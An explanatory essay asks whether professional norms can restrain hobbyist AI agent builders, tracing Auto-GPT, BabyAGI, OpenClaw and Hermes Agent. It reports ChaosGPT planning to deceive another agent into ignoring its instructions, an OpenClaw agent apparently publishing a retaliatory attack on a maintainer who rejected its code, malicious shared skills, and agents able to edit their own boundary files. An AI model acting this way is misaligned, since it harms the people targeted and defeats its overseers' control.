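# Open-source and hobbyist AI agent builders, and whether professional norms can bind them

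## How professional norms bind people, and what norm is at issue

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, repeatedly chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. If a person asks an agent to find out why a website is slow, it might read the code, change a file, run a test, look at the error and try again, all without further instructions. The companies that train the most capable models (the frontier laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) build agents, and so do many hobbyists, freelancers and small firms. Since 2023, these independent builders have released agents that anyone can download, including Auto-GPT in 2023 and OpenClaw in November 2025.

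Some AI researchers think nobody should build the most autonomous agents. If the rest of their field agreed, restraint could become a professional norm, which is a standard of conduct that people who do the same work share and uphold through disapproval and the institutions they depend on. Someone who breaks such a norm may lose a job, a licence to practise or a place to publish. Many independent builders have none of these to lose, so it is unclear whether the norm would bind them, even if the profession widely accepted it.

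### Agents, frameworks and norms

A language model on its own only produces output. An agent framework (also called a "harness" or "scaffold") is the code that gives the model tools, a memory and a loop that feeds each result back in. Independent builders mostly write frameworks and get the model from somebody else. Some rent access to a model that a company runs on its own servers, and the company can revoke that access. Others download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run without its maker's consent.

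The frameworks are often open-source software, published under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the code for any purpose. This licence is a copyright permission, not a licence to practise a profession. Open licensing also splits responsibility among a builder, who makes or modifies an agent, an operator, who runs a particular copy of it, and a maintainer, who decides which changes to the project to accept. One person can fill all three roles, or strangers on different continents can each fill one.

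The philosophers Setman and Kelly describe norms as informal social rules about what a community allows, requires or forbids, which can influence behaviour even when nobody writes them down. Cristina Bicchieri's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* summarises, adds that people prefer to follow a norm provided they believe others will too. On this account, a hobbyist builder who sees everyone else releasing unrestrained agents has lost much of the reason to hold back, even if that builder thinks the norm is a good one.

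### Employers, licences and venues

The best-known case in AI of a norm working through an employer is Google's contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage as part of targeting. Castelino (2018), in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, reported that about 4,000 employees signed a letter against the contract, and Gizmodo (2018) reported the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. On 1 June 2018 executives told staff that they would not renew the contract. But The Intercept (2018) reported that work would continue until March 2019 and that Google had not promised to refuse other military AI contracts.

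In this case, Google's staff put pressure on management, and nobody punished an employee for breaking a norm. But the case does show why employers can enforce norms so effectively. Once a few executives had decided, the work ended for everybody on the payroll. Nobody could make an equivalent decision for several thousand unconnected hobbyists.

Employers are also not very dependable enforcers. After Maven, Google published a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, but it removed the pledge in February 2025, as Nolan recounted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). In spring 2026 the company agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. It went ahead despite a letter against the deal signed by close to 600 employees, and later by around a thousand. A former employee who had quit over Maven told Nolan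 that layoffs had weakened workers' position and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organise. Staff have continued to object. DeepMind's UK workers voted to unionise, according to Engadget's *Google's Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*, and Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported the resignation of a research engineer, Sofia Liguori, in October. So even among employees, the same norm had much more force at Google in 2018 than in 2026.

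A licence can bind more tightly, at least where the law forbids people to practise without one, because the board that grants it can take it away. American states license engineers this way, and for a while some engineers hoped to bring software under the same system. Texas began to license software engineers in 1998, and a national exam followed in 2013. Only 81 candidates took the exam over five sittings, according to its administrator, the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which discontinued it after April 2019. The April 2017 sitting drew 15 first-time candidates, compared with 317 for chemical engineering, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers' article *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018).

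Part of the trouble was that candidates first had to pass a general exam in the fundamentals of engineering, and many competent software engineers lacked the background for it, as IEEE-USA InSight pointed out. There was also a more basic problem. Tim Miller, who ran exam services at NCEES, told NSPE that it is hard to get people to sit the exam if the state boards do not regulate software engineering. Developers could work without the licence, so few wanted it, and a board could not discipline them by threatening to take it away. This is as true of salaried developers at large companies as it is of hobbyists.

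The remaining way to bind people is through venues, which must accept work for it to count. Academic researchers need publications, and conferences can attach conditions to them. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, piloted an ethics review in 2020 and expanded it the next year. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The chairs conditionally accepted eight papers, requiring their authors to address the ethical problems, and all eight were eventually accepted. The chairs rejected one paper from the main track on ethical grounds.

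The same retrospective gives direct evidence that detection was patchy. The organisers had sent 882 papers to two independent committees. One committee's reviewers flagged 23 papers and the other's flagged 22, but only three papers appeared on both lists. Bengio and colleagues say some of the flags were mistakes, but chance still seems to have largely determined which papers faced an ethics review.

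The process has since grown but has not become much harsher. NeurIPS (2023) counted 502 flagged papers, 3.77% of submissions. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) says that the review "is not a disciplinary or punitive process" and that rejection for gross violations of its code of ethics is rare. In the code, NeurIPS reserves the right to reject papers and refuses research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. None of the code's headings concerns how autonomous an agent may be. Organisers could add one, but a conference can only refuse what people submit to it, so its reviewers would not assess an agent that someone posts online without writing a paper.

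### When a breach pays

All three means work by putting a price on misconduct, and a crude condition captures how. A breach pays when

gain > p × s + g

where p is the chance that somebody detects the breach, s is the sanction that follows (any cost, from lost reputation to lost work) and g is the breaker's own reluctance, the discomfort of doing something they think wrong or that people they respect think wrong.

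Suppose, using invented figures in arbitrary units, that an employee and an anonymous builder would each gain 20 from releasing a forbidden agent, and that each feels a reluctance of 5. The employee has a 50% chance of getting caught and would lose a career worth 100, so the expected penalty plus reluctance is 0.5 × 100 + 5 = 55, which exceeds the gain. The builder has a 10% chance of being identified and would lose only forum standing worth 10, so the total is 0.1 × 10 + 5 = 6, well below the gain. Because their reluctance is the same, the difference comes entirely from the expected penalty, p × s, which is 50 for the employee and 1 for the builder.

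With these figures, better detection alone would not deter the builder. Even if everyone knew who the builder was (p = 1), the total would reach only 15. To deter the builder at the original odds of being identified, the sanction would have to rise to 150, more than the employee's entire career is worth, or the reluctance from 5 to 19. The gain could also shrink, for instance if the companies that supply models made a forbidden agent less useful to build.

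The figures are invented, and the builder is an extreme case. Someone who publishes under their own name and hopes a laboratory will hire them has a lot to lose, so their position would be much closer to the employee's. The condition also treats g as fixed, whereas on Bicchieri's account it should fall as more people break the norm. Hardly anyone makes this calculation before releasing software. Still, the condition separates two restraints on a builder, outside pressure (p × s) and the builder's own scruples (g), and there is some evidence on whether a written code can strengthen those scruples.

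The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, revised its code of ethics in 2018. An article in Communications of the ACM describes the code's principles as aspirational guidance for computing professionals, whether or not they belong to the society. The code is about as close as the field has come to a norm for everyone who writes software for a living, but the ACM can only use persuasion to get non-members to follow it.

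McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the persuasion works. They recruited 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. They asked participants to imagine having just joined a fictional company as lead developer, and randomly assigned them one of two descriptions of it. One group read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The other read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then worked through 11 short dilemmas, many adapted from real questions on a developers' forum, and picked one of two actions or "unsure" for each.

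Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to how students or professionals responded to any of the 11 dilemmas. In one dilemma, they had to choose between staying late at the office and copying company data to a personal drive so they could work at home. The share of professionals who chose to stay late was 84% both among those who had seen the code (41 of 49) and among those who had not (47 of 56).

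This is decent evidence against expecting much from a written code, but it has limits. The sample was small enough that it could have missed a modest effect, and participants only reported what they would do. The control group had also read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a specific code with a general appeal. People who had read neither might have done worse than both groups. The experiment also did not test sanctions. Studies in other occupations have had mixed results, with several finding that codes reduce unethical choices.

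In a study by McNamara and colleagues, 19 students recognised that a dilemma about software that cheats an emissions test resembled the Volkswagen scandal. None of them said they would build the software, while students who did not mention the scandal were significantly more willing to. This incidental result is a correlation from a single question, so it is weak evidence, but the researchers take it as a hint that remembering a disaster may influence developers more than a list of principles does.

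### Restraint about autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) states the norm at issue most clearly. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh, Alexandra Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli wrote it at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and code, so the call came from within open AI development. They sort systems into five levels by how much the model controls.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still control |
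|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | Everything |
| Router | Which branch of the program runs, and when | How each function works |
| Tool call | How a function runs, including the tool and its inputs | What functions the program performs |
| Multi-step agent | Whether to continue, and which step to take, when and how | What functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

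Systems at the multi-step level and beyond are agents in the sense used above, models that act repeatedly towards a goal. The strong form of the norm forbids only the systems described in the last row.

Mitchell and colleagues consider how rising autonomy affects 14 values, including privacy, efficiency and truthfulness. They find that for some, such as efficiency, the benefits and risks both grow, while for privacy, safety and security only the risk grows. Up to the multi-step level of autonomy, developers determine what code an agent can reach, and can limit the damage in advance by, for example, blocking communication with third parties. An agent that writes and runs new code can open security breaches that no developer foresaw. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people found the error by checking one warning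 system against another. They conclude that full autonomy brings many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit, and that semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control, offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

They consider the opposing arguments that full autonomy could help people understand human intelligence, and that a fully autonomous general intelligence could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. They reply that people should keep some control over such a system too.

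The argument rests on a review of products and literature and on reasoning about them. It includes no measurements of how often agents at each level did harm. If the table is taken literally, the finding of "no clear benefit" is also outdated, because coding agents, which write and run code, have since become ordinary working tools. But the paper's text defines full autonomy more narrowly, as the ability to write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints", so a coding agent confined to a restricted environment may not count.

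This ambiguity makes the norm hard to enforce. Under the literal reading, a huge number of developers are already in breach. Under the narrower one, somebody has to judge whether an agent's constraints are real, and an outsider often cannot tell from the code because the operator may have switched them off. Either way, p falls, because people can hardly disapprove of a breach they cannot recognise.

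Weaker forms of the norm avoid some of this because they cover how builders and operators run an agent and leave open whether to build one. Human approval means that the agent waits for a person to agree before it takes a consequential action. Isolation means running the agent where it cannot reach files, accounts or networks that the task does not need. Disclosure means telling the people affected that an agent did the work.

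Developers already write down some of these rules without being asked. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) examined 40,079 configuration files from 8,893 repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub. These files contain the written instructions and settings that a software project gives its coding agents. The study found statements matching at least one of Australia's eight AI ethics principles in 39.4% of files and 61.5% of repositories. Statements about accountability mostly required human approval, while those about transparency mostly told the agent to explain and honestly report its work to developers and maintainers. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that some open-source projects set disclosure rules for human contributors who use AI.

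This is encouraging for the weaker forms, though less than the percentages suggest. Many of the statements may be plain good engineering, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, and whether agents obey them remains untested. The sample also included only repositories with at least two contributors, which leaves out hobbyists who work alone. And a developer who makes an agent ask before it deletes files is protecting their own files. Under the condition above, they gain little by breaking such a rule, so even a weak norm will seem to hold. A norm is tested harder when approval prompts slow the agent down and somebody else would bear the damage, or when it requires a builder not to build the most capable version.

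Can any of these forms of restraint work on people who have no employer, licence or conference to answer to? If other developers' disapproval is too weak to restrain them, should the companies that supply the models and host the code do so, or should independent builders be left alone?

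## From Auto-GPT to OpenClaw: how the projects work and who builds them

Whether professional norms can bind independent builders depends on what they make, how easily an operator can change it, who they are, and what they could lose.

### BabyAGI's task list

In March 2023 Yohei Nakajima, a partner at the Seattle venture capital firm Untapped Capital, noticed people asking ChatGPT to act as a start-up co-founder. He wondered whether a program could run the whole company, and posted a prototype on Twitter. A friend nicknamed the idea BabyAGI, after artificial general intelligence (Kahn, 2023, *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*). Nakajima realised only afterwards that his program was better suited to working through tasks than to founding companies.

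The version he published in early April had 105 lines of code. The operator writes an objective and a first task, and the script then repeats four steps, which the README file for BabyAGI sets out:

1. The script takes the first task off the list and sends it to the model with the objective and any relevant earlier results. The model returns some text.
2. The script stores that text in a vector database, which can later find passages by similarity of meaning.
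3. In a second request, the script shows the model the objective, the latest result and the remaining tasks, and asks for new tasks.
4. In a third request, it asks the model to put the list in order of priority.

The "execution agent", "task creation agent" and "prioritization agent" described in the README are three differently worded requests to a language model.

If the objective is to plan a birthday party, the first task might be to list what the party needs, and the model might return a venue, a cake and invitations. The script stores the list, and the second request turns it into three new tasks. The third request moves the venue to the top, because nobody can write the invitations without an address. The script then starts again with the venue.

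Nakajima's original would have run into trouble at this point because it had no tools. It would have written a paragraph about finding a venue, stored it as a result and moved on to the cake. Kahn reported that the original did not execute its own responses, though other developers soon built versions that did. The first BabyAGI therefore barely qualified as an agent under the definition used here, which requires carrying out actions. It also could not recognise when the party was planned. It ran in an infinite loop, and the README warned that running it continuously could use a lot of paid model access.

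Nakajima also released a description of the system that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had written from the code in the style of a research paper. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications* reproduces the description's abstract, which lists a "security/safety agent" among possible future improvements.

### Auto-GPT's commands

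Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023, and by mid-April it had grown to about 7,300 lines of code, compared with about 800 for BabyAGI, according to Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy*. Its tools let it search the web, read and write files, run code, start other agents and post tweets. The LessWrong post *Auto GPT open sourced disaster* quotes an early project description of Auto-GPT as a program that "autonomously develops and manages businesses to increase net worth".

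*Exploring Autonomous Agents*, published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, explains the loop using the unicorn party example. It is by an investor at the firm who spent an afternoon reading the code of several agents. On each turn, Auto-GPT sends the model the goal, a list of available commands and as much of the history as the model can take in at once. The model replies in a fixed format, giving its reasoning and then one command. Auto-GPT can send a second request for the model to assess whether the proposed action is good or bad, and why. It then runs the command, adds the result to the history and begins the next turn. The pattern of alternating reasoning and action comes from ReAct, a prompting method that Yao and colleagues published in 2022.

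In Sequoia's example, the model began by sensibly proposing to look through earlier notes about the daughter's interests, and issued a command to read a file named "daughter_preferences.txt", which did not exist.

By default, Auto-GPT needed a person to approve each command. According to its README, operators typed "y" to approve one command, "y" with a number to approve that many in a row, or "n" to quit. They could also type feedback for the model to use on the next turn. A separate setting limited the agent's file access to one workspace folder. The user guide for AutoGPT, as the project later spelled its name, advised against turning this setting off unless the agent was running somewhere it could do no damage. Auto-GPT therefore had versions of human approval and isolation, two of the weaker forms of restraint, although no professional body had asked for them.

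### Continuous mode and ChaosGPT

Operators could remove the approval step by adding the "--continuous" option to the command that started the program. The guide marked this mode with a skull and said it was not recommended. It warned that the agent might run forever or "carry out actions you would not usually authorize", and told operators to use it at their own risk. Another option capped the number of steps.

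In continuous mode, Auto-GPT could write new code and run it without anyone's approval, so on a literal reading it belongs in the last row of Mitchell and colleagues' table, which covers systems they think nobody should develop. To comply with that norm, Richards would have had to leave continuous mode out. But the code was open, and a competent programmer could easily have added it back.

Within a week of the release, someone set up a copy of Auto-GPT in continuous mode under the name ChaosGPT, to make a point or perhaps a joke. Inquirer's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To "Destroy Humanity"* (2023) describes the maker as an anonymous YouTuber. The goals included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. According to Republic World's *What is ChaosGPT, the evil twin of AutoGPT*, the program displayed its warning and a prompt to continue, and the operator typed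 "y".

Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023) reports that ChaosGPT then searched Google for the most destructive weapons and found an article about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear device tested in 1961. It decided to tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in such weapons. Next, it started a second agent to do more research, but that agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT planned to deceive the second agent into ignoring its instructions, and when this failed, went back to searching Google. By the time Vice published, the experiment had produced two tweets on an account with 19 followers.

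The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, judged in its *AI Safety Newsletter #2* that ChaosGPT had neither the intelligence nor the means to operate a dangerous weapon. The organisation was still concerned about what individual bad actors might do with such agents, and about how little human oversight the agents had.

The episode is weak evidence about danger but more useful evidence about warnings. The operator read that the mode was dangerous and used it anyway, and the warning may even have made the video better. A member of Auto-GPT's chat server posted the video with the comment "This is not funny". Norms rely on that sort of disapproval, but the maker was anonymous. OpenAI was better placed to intervene because it could have cut off ChaosGPT's access to the model, which The Decoder reported was through the company's paid service.

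### Why the agents of 2023 got stuck

Auto-GPT was much better at planning than at doing. Sequoia's article compares the agents of spring 2023 to new MBA graduates, who can describe a plausible solution but are very poor at carrying it out. One agent tried to open a tweet and received an authorisation error. A person would probably have tried logging in, but the agent did not infer that this might change the response.

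A web page could also be too long for the model to take in, and the history of a long task eventually exceeded the model's limit too. Models invented files and commands. A Sequoia article reported that an agent able to write and run any code got stuck more often than it produced something new that worked, and suggested removing some of the more powerful commands until models improved. The Center for AI Safety also observed that these agents struggled with long-term planning and repeated their own mistakes.

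Long tasks suffered most because the chance of failure grows with each step. If an agent gets each step right with probability q and cannot recover from an error, its chance of completing n steps is qⁿ. With q at 95%, it finishes a ten-step task about 60% of the time and a fifty-step task only about 8% of the time. With q at 99%, it finishes the fifty-step task about 61% of the time. These figures are invented, and real agents can sometimes recover, but the example shows how a modest improvement in the model can make the same loop practical to use.

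None of this evidence comes from a controlled test. Sequoia's article is based on one person's reading of the code and a few runs. But Sequoia invests in AI companies, so it had little reason to undersell agents, and the developers broadly agreed with its assessment. They warned in Auto-GPT's README that the program might not perform well in complex business settings, and asked users to share their results if it did.

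Sequoia's author thought agents would also need better models before they truly worked. Independent builders mostly could not supply those models. Latent Space pointed out that neither Auto-GPT nor BabyAGI involved training a model or any deep innovation in machine learning.

BabyAGI did not solve real problems well, but it taught thousands of developers the loop pattern, according to VIPS's *BabyAGI (Original 2023)*. The same source traces BabyAGI's influence on CrewAI and LangGraph, two of the frameworks developers used in 2024 and 2025. CrewAI divides work among several agents with assigned roles, while LangGraph has the developer lay out the possible steps as a graph, which leaves less for the model to decide. Nakajima archived the original BabyAGI in September 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *BabyAGI*.

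### How OpenClaw works

Peter Steinberger launched OpenClaw in November 2025. He first named it Clawdbot, but *Agentic AI* reports that Anthropic asked for a change because the name was too close to that of its model, Claude. It became Moltbot and then OpenClaw. The biggest changes from Auto-GPT are outside the core loop, which still resembles Auto-GPT's. A model chooses a tool, the framework runs it, and the result goes back to the model.

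OpenClaw's central component is the Gateway, a program that runs continuously on the operator's own computer or server. It connects the model to tools and to chat services such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Signal and iMessage. The operator messages the agent as they would a friend and gets the answer in the same chat.

Suppose the unicorn party's organiser texts the agent on Telegram and asks it to find a venue. The Gateway first checks that the operator has approved the sender. It then opens a session and sends the model the message and the contents of several text files. The model might output a request to search the operator's notes, in which case the Gateway runs the search and returns the result. The Gateway handles further requests the same way until the model has an answer to send. If the organiser texts "somewhere indoors" halfway through, the Gateway can pass the correction to the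 model before its next step.

The text files do much of what a programmer would once have done in code. According to OpenClaw's documentation, AGENTS.md holds operating instructions, USER.md describes the operator, and SOUL.md sets the agent's persona, tone and boundaries. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, by Bau Lab, a research group that runs several of these agents, describes SOUL.md as defining who the agent is and notes that the agent reads it at the start of every session.

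Memory works the same way. OpenClaw keeps long-term facts in a file named MEMORY.md and running observations in dated daily notes. The agent retains only what it saves to disk, so an operator can read all of it by opening the files.

This openness is convenient, but it also lets an operator easily delete any restraint in the files, such as a boundary in SOUL.md. The agent could in principle do this too, because it has tools for editing files in the same folder. As with the configuration files that Gao and colleagues studied, writing down a rule does not ensure that the model will follow it.

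OpenClaw also runs when nobody has sent it a message. By default, the agent woke every 30 minutes, according to the January version of OpenClaw's documentation, *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026). The standard prompt tells it to read a file of standing instructions if there is one, consider outstanding tasks, and "Checkup sometimes on your human" during the day. An operator can change the interval or set it to zero to turn the feature off. For jobs that need an exact time, such as a report at nine every morning, OpenClaw's *Cron vs Heartbeat* recommends a separate scheduler.

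Operators extend the agent by installing skills, which are folders of written instructions for particular jobs. People share skills through a public directory, ClawHub, and some have uploaded malicious ones. Operators can install a skill instead of working out a procedure themselves, so one person's improvement can reach many agents quickly.

According to OpenClaw's README, the agent's tools run directly on the operator's machine in the main session unless the operator sets up a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the tools can reach. The README also includes a warning to treat incoming messages as untrusted. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* notes that this self-hosted design leaves users responsible for more of the security configuration.

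The default has changed a lot since 2023. Auto-GPT waited for a "y" before each action, and its developers put a skull next to the option to run unattended. OpenClaw runs unattended every half hour by default. This is not quite equivalent to running Auto-GPT unattended, because OpenClaw may have nothing to do on most heartbeats and an operator can restrict its tools. But a norm against agents that act without being asked would forbid OpenClaw's default behavior.

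### Changing the model

OpenClaw's operator chooses a provider and a model in a settings file, and can change them without rebuilding the agent. This was already possible in a cruder form in 2023, when BabyAGI could run on Meta's Llama model. BabyAGI's README stated that links to model downloads were forbidden in the repository and would be deleted immediately.

Hermes Agent is a similar framework from Nous Research, a company that also releases open-weight models. Nous Research's *The agent that grows with you* describes an agent that runs on a server, answers through chat services and carries out scheduled jobs. When it solves a hard problem, it writes a skill document recording how it did so, and loads that document for similar tasks. It can also hand parts of a job to separate copies of itself.

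The README for Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* lists open-weight models, including GLM, Kimi and Nemotron, alongside OpenAI's. Nous Research's documentation also lists Anthropic and Google, so Hermes Agent works well with open-weight models but isn't limited to them. NVIDIA's NemoClaw is more closely tied to open-weight models. A single command installs OpenClaw with NVIDIA's open Nemotron models and a secure environment to run them in.

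Changing the model also changes who can stop the agent. Ollama, which makes software for running models on a personal computer, publishes instructions for connecting Hermes Agent to a model on the same machine. The operator leaves the access key field blank because there is no account with a model provider, and so none that a provider could close to stop the agent. How much this matters will depend on how capable such a model is.

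Hermes Agent is an agent framework, but builders can also use it to help train models. It can generate thousands of records of an agent using tools, export them as training data, and connect to software for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Training a frontier model from scratch is still far beyond a hobbyist, but a builder with these tools could adapt an existing open-weight model to work better as an agent.

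### From a weekend project to a foundation

Steinberger has described OpenClaw as his "playground project". In February 2026, about three months after the launch, he announced on his blog that he was joining OpenAI. He had spent the previous week in San Francisco talking to the major laboratories. He wrote that he could see OpenClaw becoming a large company, but he had already spent 13 years building a company and did not want to do it again. His next aim was to build "an agent that even my mum can use", which would require access to the newest models and more thought about safety.

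He promised that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and remain open source. In July 2026 OpenClaw announced that the foundation was a registered American non-profit with ten named full-time staff, six in engineering and four in operations. Its stated purpose is to keep the project independent and under the open-source MIT licence. Steinberger still makes the decisions, "especially the technical ones".

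Many large organisations now have a stake in the project. The University of Michigan is the foundation's largest donor. OpenAI is another major donor and pays for some of the model use. It has also set up an internal team under Steinberger to improve the project. Microsoft has built a product on OpenClaw's code. Red Hat, an open-source software company, employs one of the core maintainers. Tencent has added full-time maintainers who work partly on security.

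The foundation wants OpenClaw to be "the Switzerland of AI", neutral ground for every laboratory. That neutrality is hard to take entirely at face value, because one laboratory employs the person who makes the decisions and also helps to fund the foundation. But the same ties also expose the project to pressure to follow norms. In November 2025 Steinberger was an independent developer with a side project. He now has an employer, donors and partners, any of whom could object if OpenClaw did something they found unacceptable.

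They have much less influence over people who take the code and leave. The MIT licence allows anyone to create a fork (a copy developed separately, without the original maintainers' permission) and remove any restraint the foundation adds. The announcement also includes a principle that conflicts with outside control: "Your agent, your machine, your rules."

Version 2.0 followed in August 2026. Setup now looks for models and subscriptions that the operator already has, and several people can share one agent session. InfoQ reported that some users upgraded smoothly, while others lost automations or found that their Gateway had stopped working. Steinberger said the team had moved from coding tools on their own computers to a shared OpenClaw agent that tracks and coordinates everyone's work on the framework.

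### What the numbers count

The most widely quoted measure of these projects is their GitHub stars. A star is a bookmark that anyone with an account can add without ever running the software, so stars measure attention rather than use. In spring 2023 Sequoia's author noted that Auto-GPT had passed PyTorch, a standard tool for machine learning, and the Python language in stars. Auto-GPT was getting far more attention than use at the time, and its developers were still asking to hear from anyone who had got it to work well for a business.

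OpenClaw's star count has the same weakness. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine*, an undated article that covers the first two months of 2026, put the count at 247,000. In its July announcement, the foundation described OpenClaw as the fastest-growing repository in GitHub's history.

The foundation also claimed in July that 4.5 million "new claws" appear every week. This figure comes closer to measuring use, but the announcement doesn't explain how it was calculated. At that rate, there would be more than 100 million claws within six months. The count may well include repeat installations, automated tests and agents that people tried once and abandoned.

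The contributor figures are more solid, because GitHub records each accepted change. According to the release post for OpenClaw 2.0, 933 people contributed to that version, 569 of them for the first time, through more than 16,000 pull requests, or proposed changes. TechSpot repeated these figures and reported that those pull requests made up about half of all the project had ever merged. The average is about 17 per contributor, but in open-source projects a small core of people usually does most of the work.

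Amplifying's *Hermes Agent*, an undated profile on a site that tracks coding agents, ranks the agent first among coding apps on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. The ranking is based on how much text the models process, so a few heavy users could account for much of it, and it excludes anyone who runs a model at home. The same site could not detect any public code on GitHub that was provably the agent's work. People are evidently using Hermes Agent heavily, but outsiders have little evidence for checking what it has done.

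### Who the builders are

The founders of these projects have professional standing to lose. Richards, who lives in Edinburgh, founded Significant Gravitas, a company that applies video game techniques to other kinds of software. Steinberger had built a software company. Nakajima told Kahn that he was primarily an investor and was surprised when other developers started running his code. In BabyAGI's README, he apologised for being slow to review changes, explaining that he ran a venture capital firm by day and reviewed them after his children had gone to bed.

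All three published under their own names and had business reputations that public criticism could harm. No professional body or employer had authority over their projects. Nakajima had not yet learned the customs of open source. Latent Space said in April 2023 that the most successful new projects seemed to come from people new to open source, and wondered whether experience mattered much.

The people who contribute to the projects are more varied and much harder to identify. OpenClaw's README thanks hundreds of contributors, some by full name but many only by username. A few of the accounts are labelled as bots. Contributors who go by a username may still have something at stake, since a person can build a reputation under one over many years, and some profiles link to a real name. But a maintainer who wanted to punish an unknown contributor could do little beyond refusing their changes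 and blocking the account.

Some of them have no connection to the profession. The foundation says that thousands of people made their first ever pull request to OpenClaw, and that many users had never written code before. The project welcomes AI-assisted changes, and Steinberger jokingly calls the contributions "prompt requests" because people get an AI model to write them. A first-time contributor may never have worked with an engineer or heard of the ACM's code of ethics.

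They do have a community, though. The foundation says that by July 2026 supporters had held 34 OpenClaw events in 16 countries over five months, and that nearly 30,000 people had signed up. They also meet on a busy chat server and share skills through a directory. A newcomer who wants other OpenClaw users' respect has some reason to care what they think, even without a professional reputation to protect.

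## The case that no professional norm can bind these builders

Soon after Auto-GPT's release, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that nobody could stop people from building agents. In *On AutoGPT* (2023), he wrote that the best plan was to have AI systems that were not agents, but that it would work only if people didn't wrap agent code around language models. He said they had already had the chance to refrain, and it "didn't go great". He took ChaosGPT as proof that someone will quickly try even the most foolish instruction. He therefore wanted people to build agents early, while models were weak, to avoid an "agent overhang", in which people suddenly turn models into agents after the models have become very capable.

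Mowshowitz has since made a similar point about legislation, arguing in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026) that no law can both let anyone publish any open model they like and deal with catastrophic risks. A norm that builders can freely ignore has the same problem and carries weaker penalties.

Mowshowitz mostly asserts that agents are unstoppable. A fuller argument that professional norms cannot bind independent builders has four premises:

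1. A norm against profitable conduct holds only if somebody punishes breaches.
2. Punishment requires an employer, a licence or a venue.
3. Independent builders have none of these.
4. One determined breaker is enough, because anyone can copy the code.

The argument depends heavily on the fourth premise. Even if most builders have a conscience, a reputation or a boss, the argument requires only one builder whom professional norms can't reach.

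### Norms without punishment

The first premise follows from the deterrence condition if builders have few scruples. The frontier laboratories seem to be an example. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that leading developers increasingly thought a slowdown might be necessary, but that none could risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by breaking an agreement whatever the others do, even though all would prefer that everyone kept it. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international framework that could slow development. They evidently did not expect professional disapproval to be enough to slow it.

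But people also follow many norms that nobody enforces. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that even people who think Victorian clothes look better than modern ones almost never wear them in the street, because it is "not done". She also notes that countries have barely pursued human cloning or human genetic manipulation, although they never explicitly coordinated and might have gained an advantage over their rivals by pursuing them.

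Her examples vary in how much they prove. Little is at stake in wearing a top hat. The genetic example is closer to the case of AI agents. Most people may have followed that norm out of conviction, but somebody in China broke it by editing the genes of babies, and the state sent him to prison.

Grace also questions how much builders would gain. If they believed that an agent would probably ruin them, they would have no more reason to build it than any other useless machine. A commenter on *On AutoGPT* made a milder prediction, that operators whose agents wasted their money would learn to set spending limits, and that when agents harmed other people, public anger would create "pressure to conform and run safe bots". Another reader had already written a kill switch for Auto-GPT and submitted it to the project, apparently unasked. A third replied that people could retrain a model to remove its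 ethical limits.

So the first premise is false of many people. It is much more plausible for the least scrupulous builder in a large group, and the fourth premise is about that builder.

### Reputation

The second premise leaves out reputation. A builder who publishes under their own name can lose collaborators, customers and future job offers even if no institution judges them. For a hobbyist who mainly wants admiration, disapproval can also take away the reward for building the agent. Disapproval did not have that effect on ChaosGPT's maker, who attracted an audience by doing something outrageous.

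Reputation also can restrain only builders who can be identified. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* describes what happened after Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the plotting library Matplotlib, rejected code from an OpenClaw agent called "MJ Rathbun". Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for contributions and had reserved the task for new programmers. The agent apparently searched through Shambaugh's past work and published an article accusing him of hypocrisy and selfishness. Shambaugh believed it had acted autonomously but could not prove it. When The Decoder reported the case, nobody had claimed responsibility and the agent was still active on GitHub.

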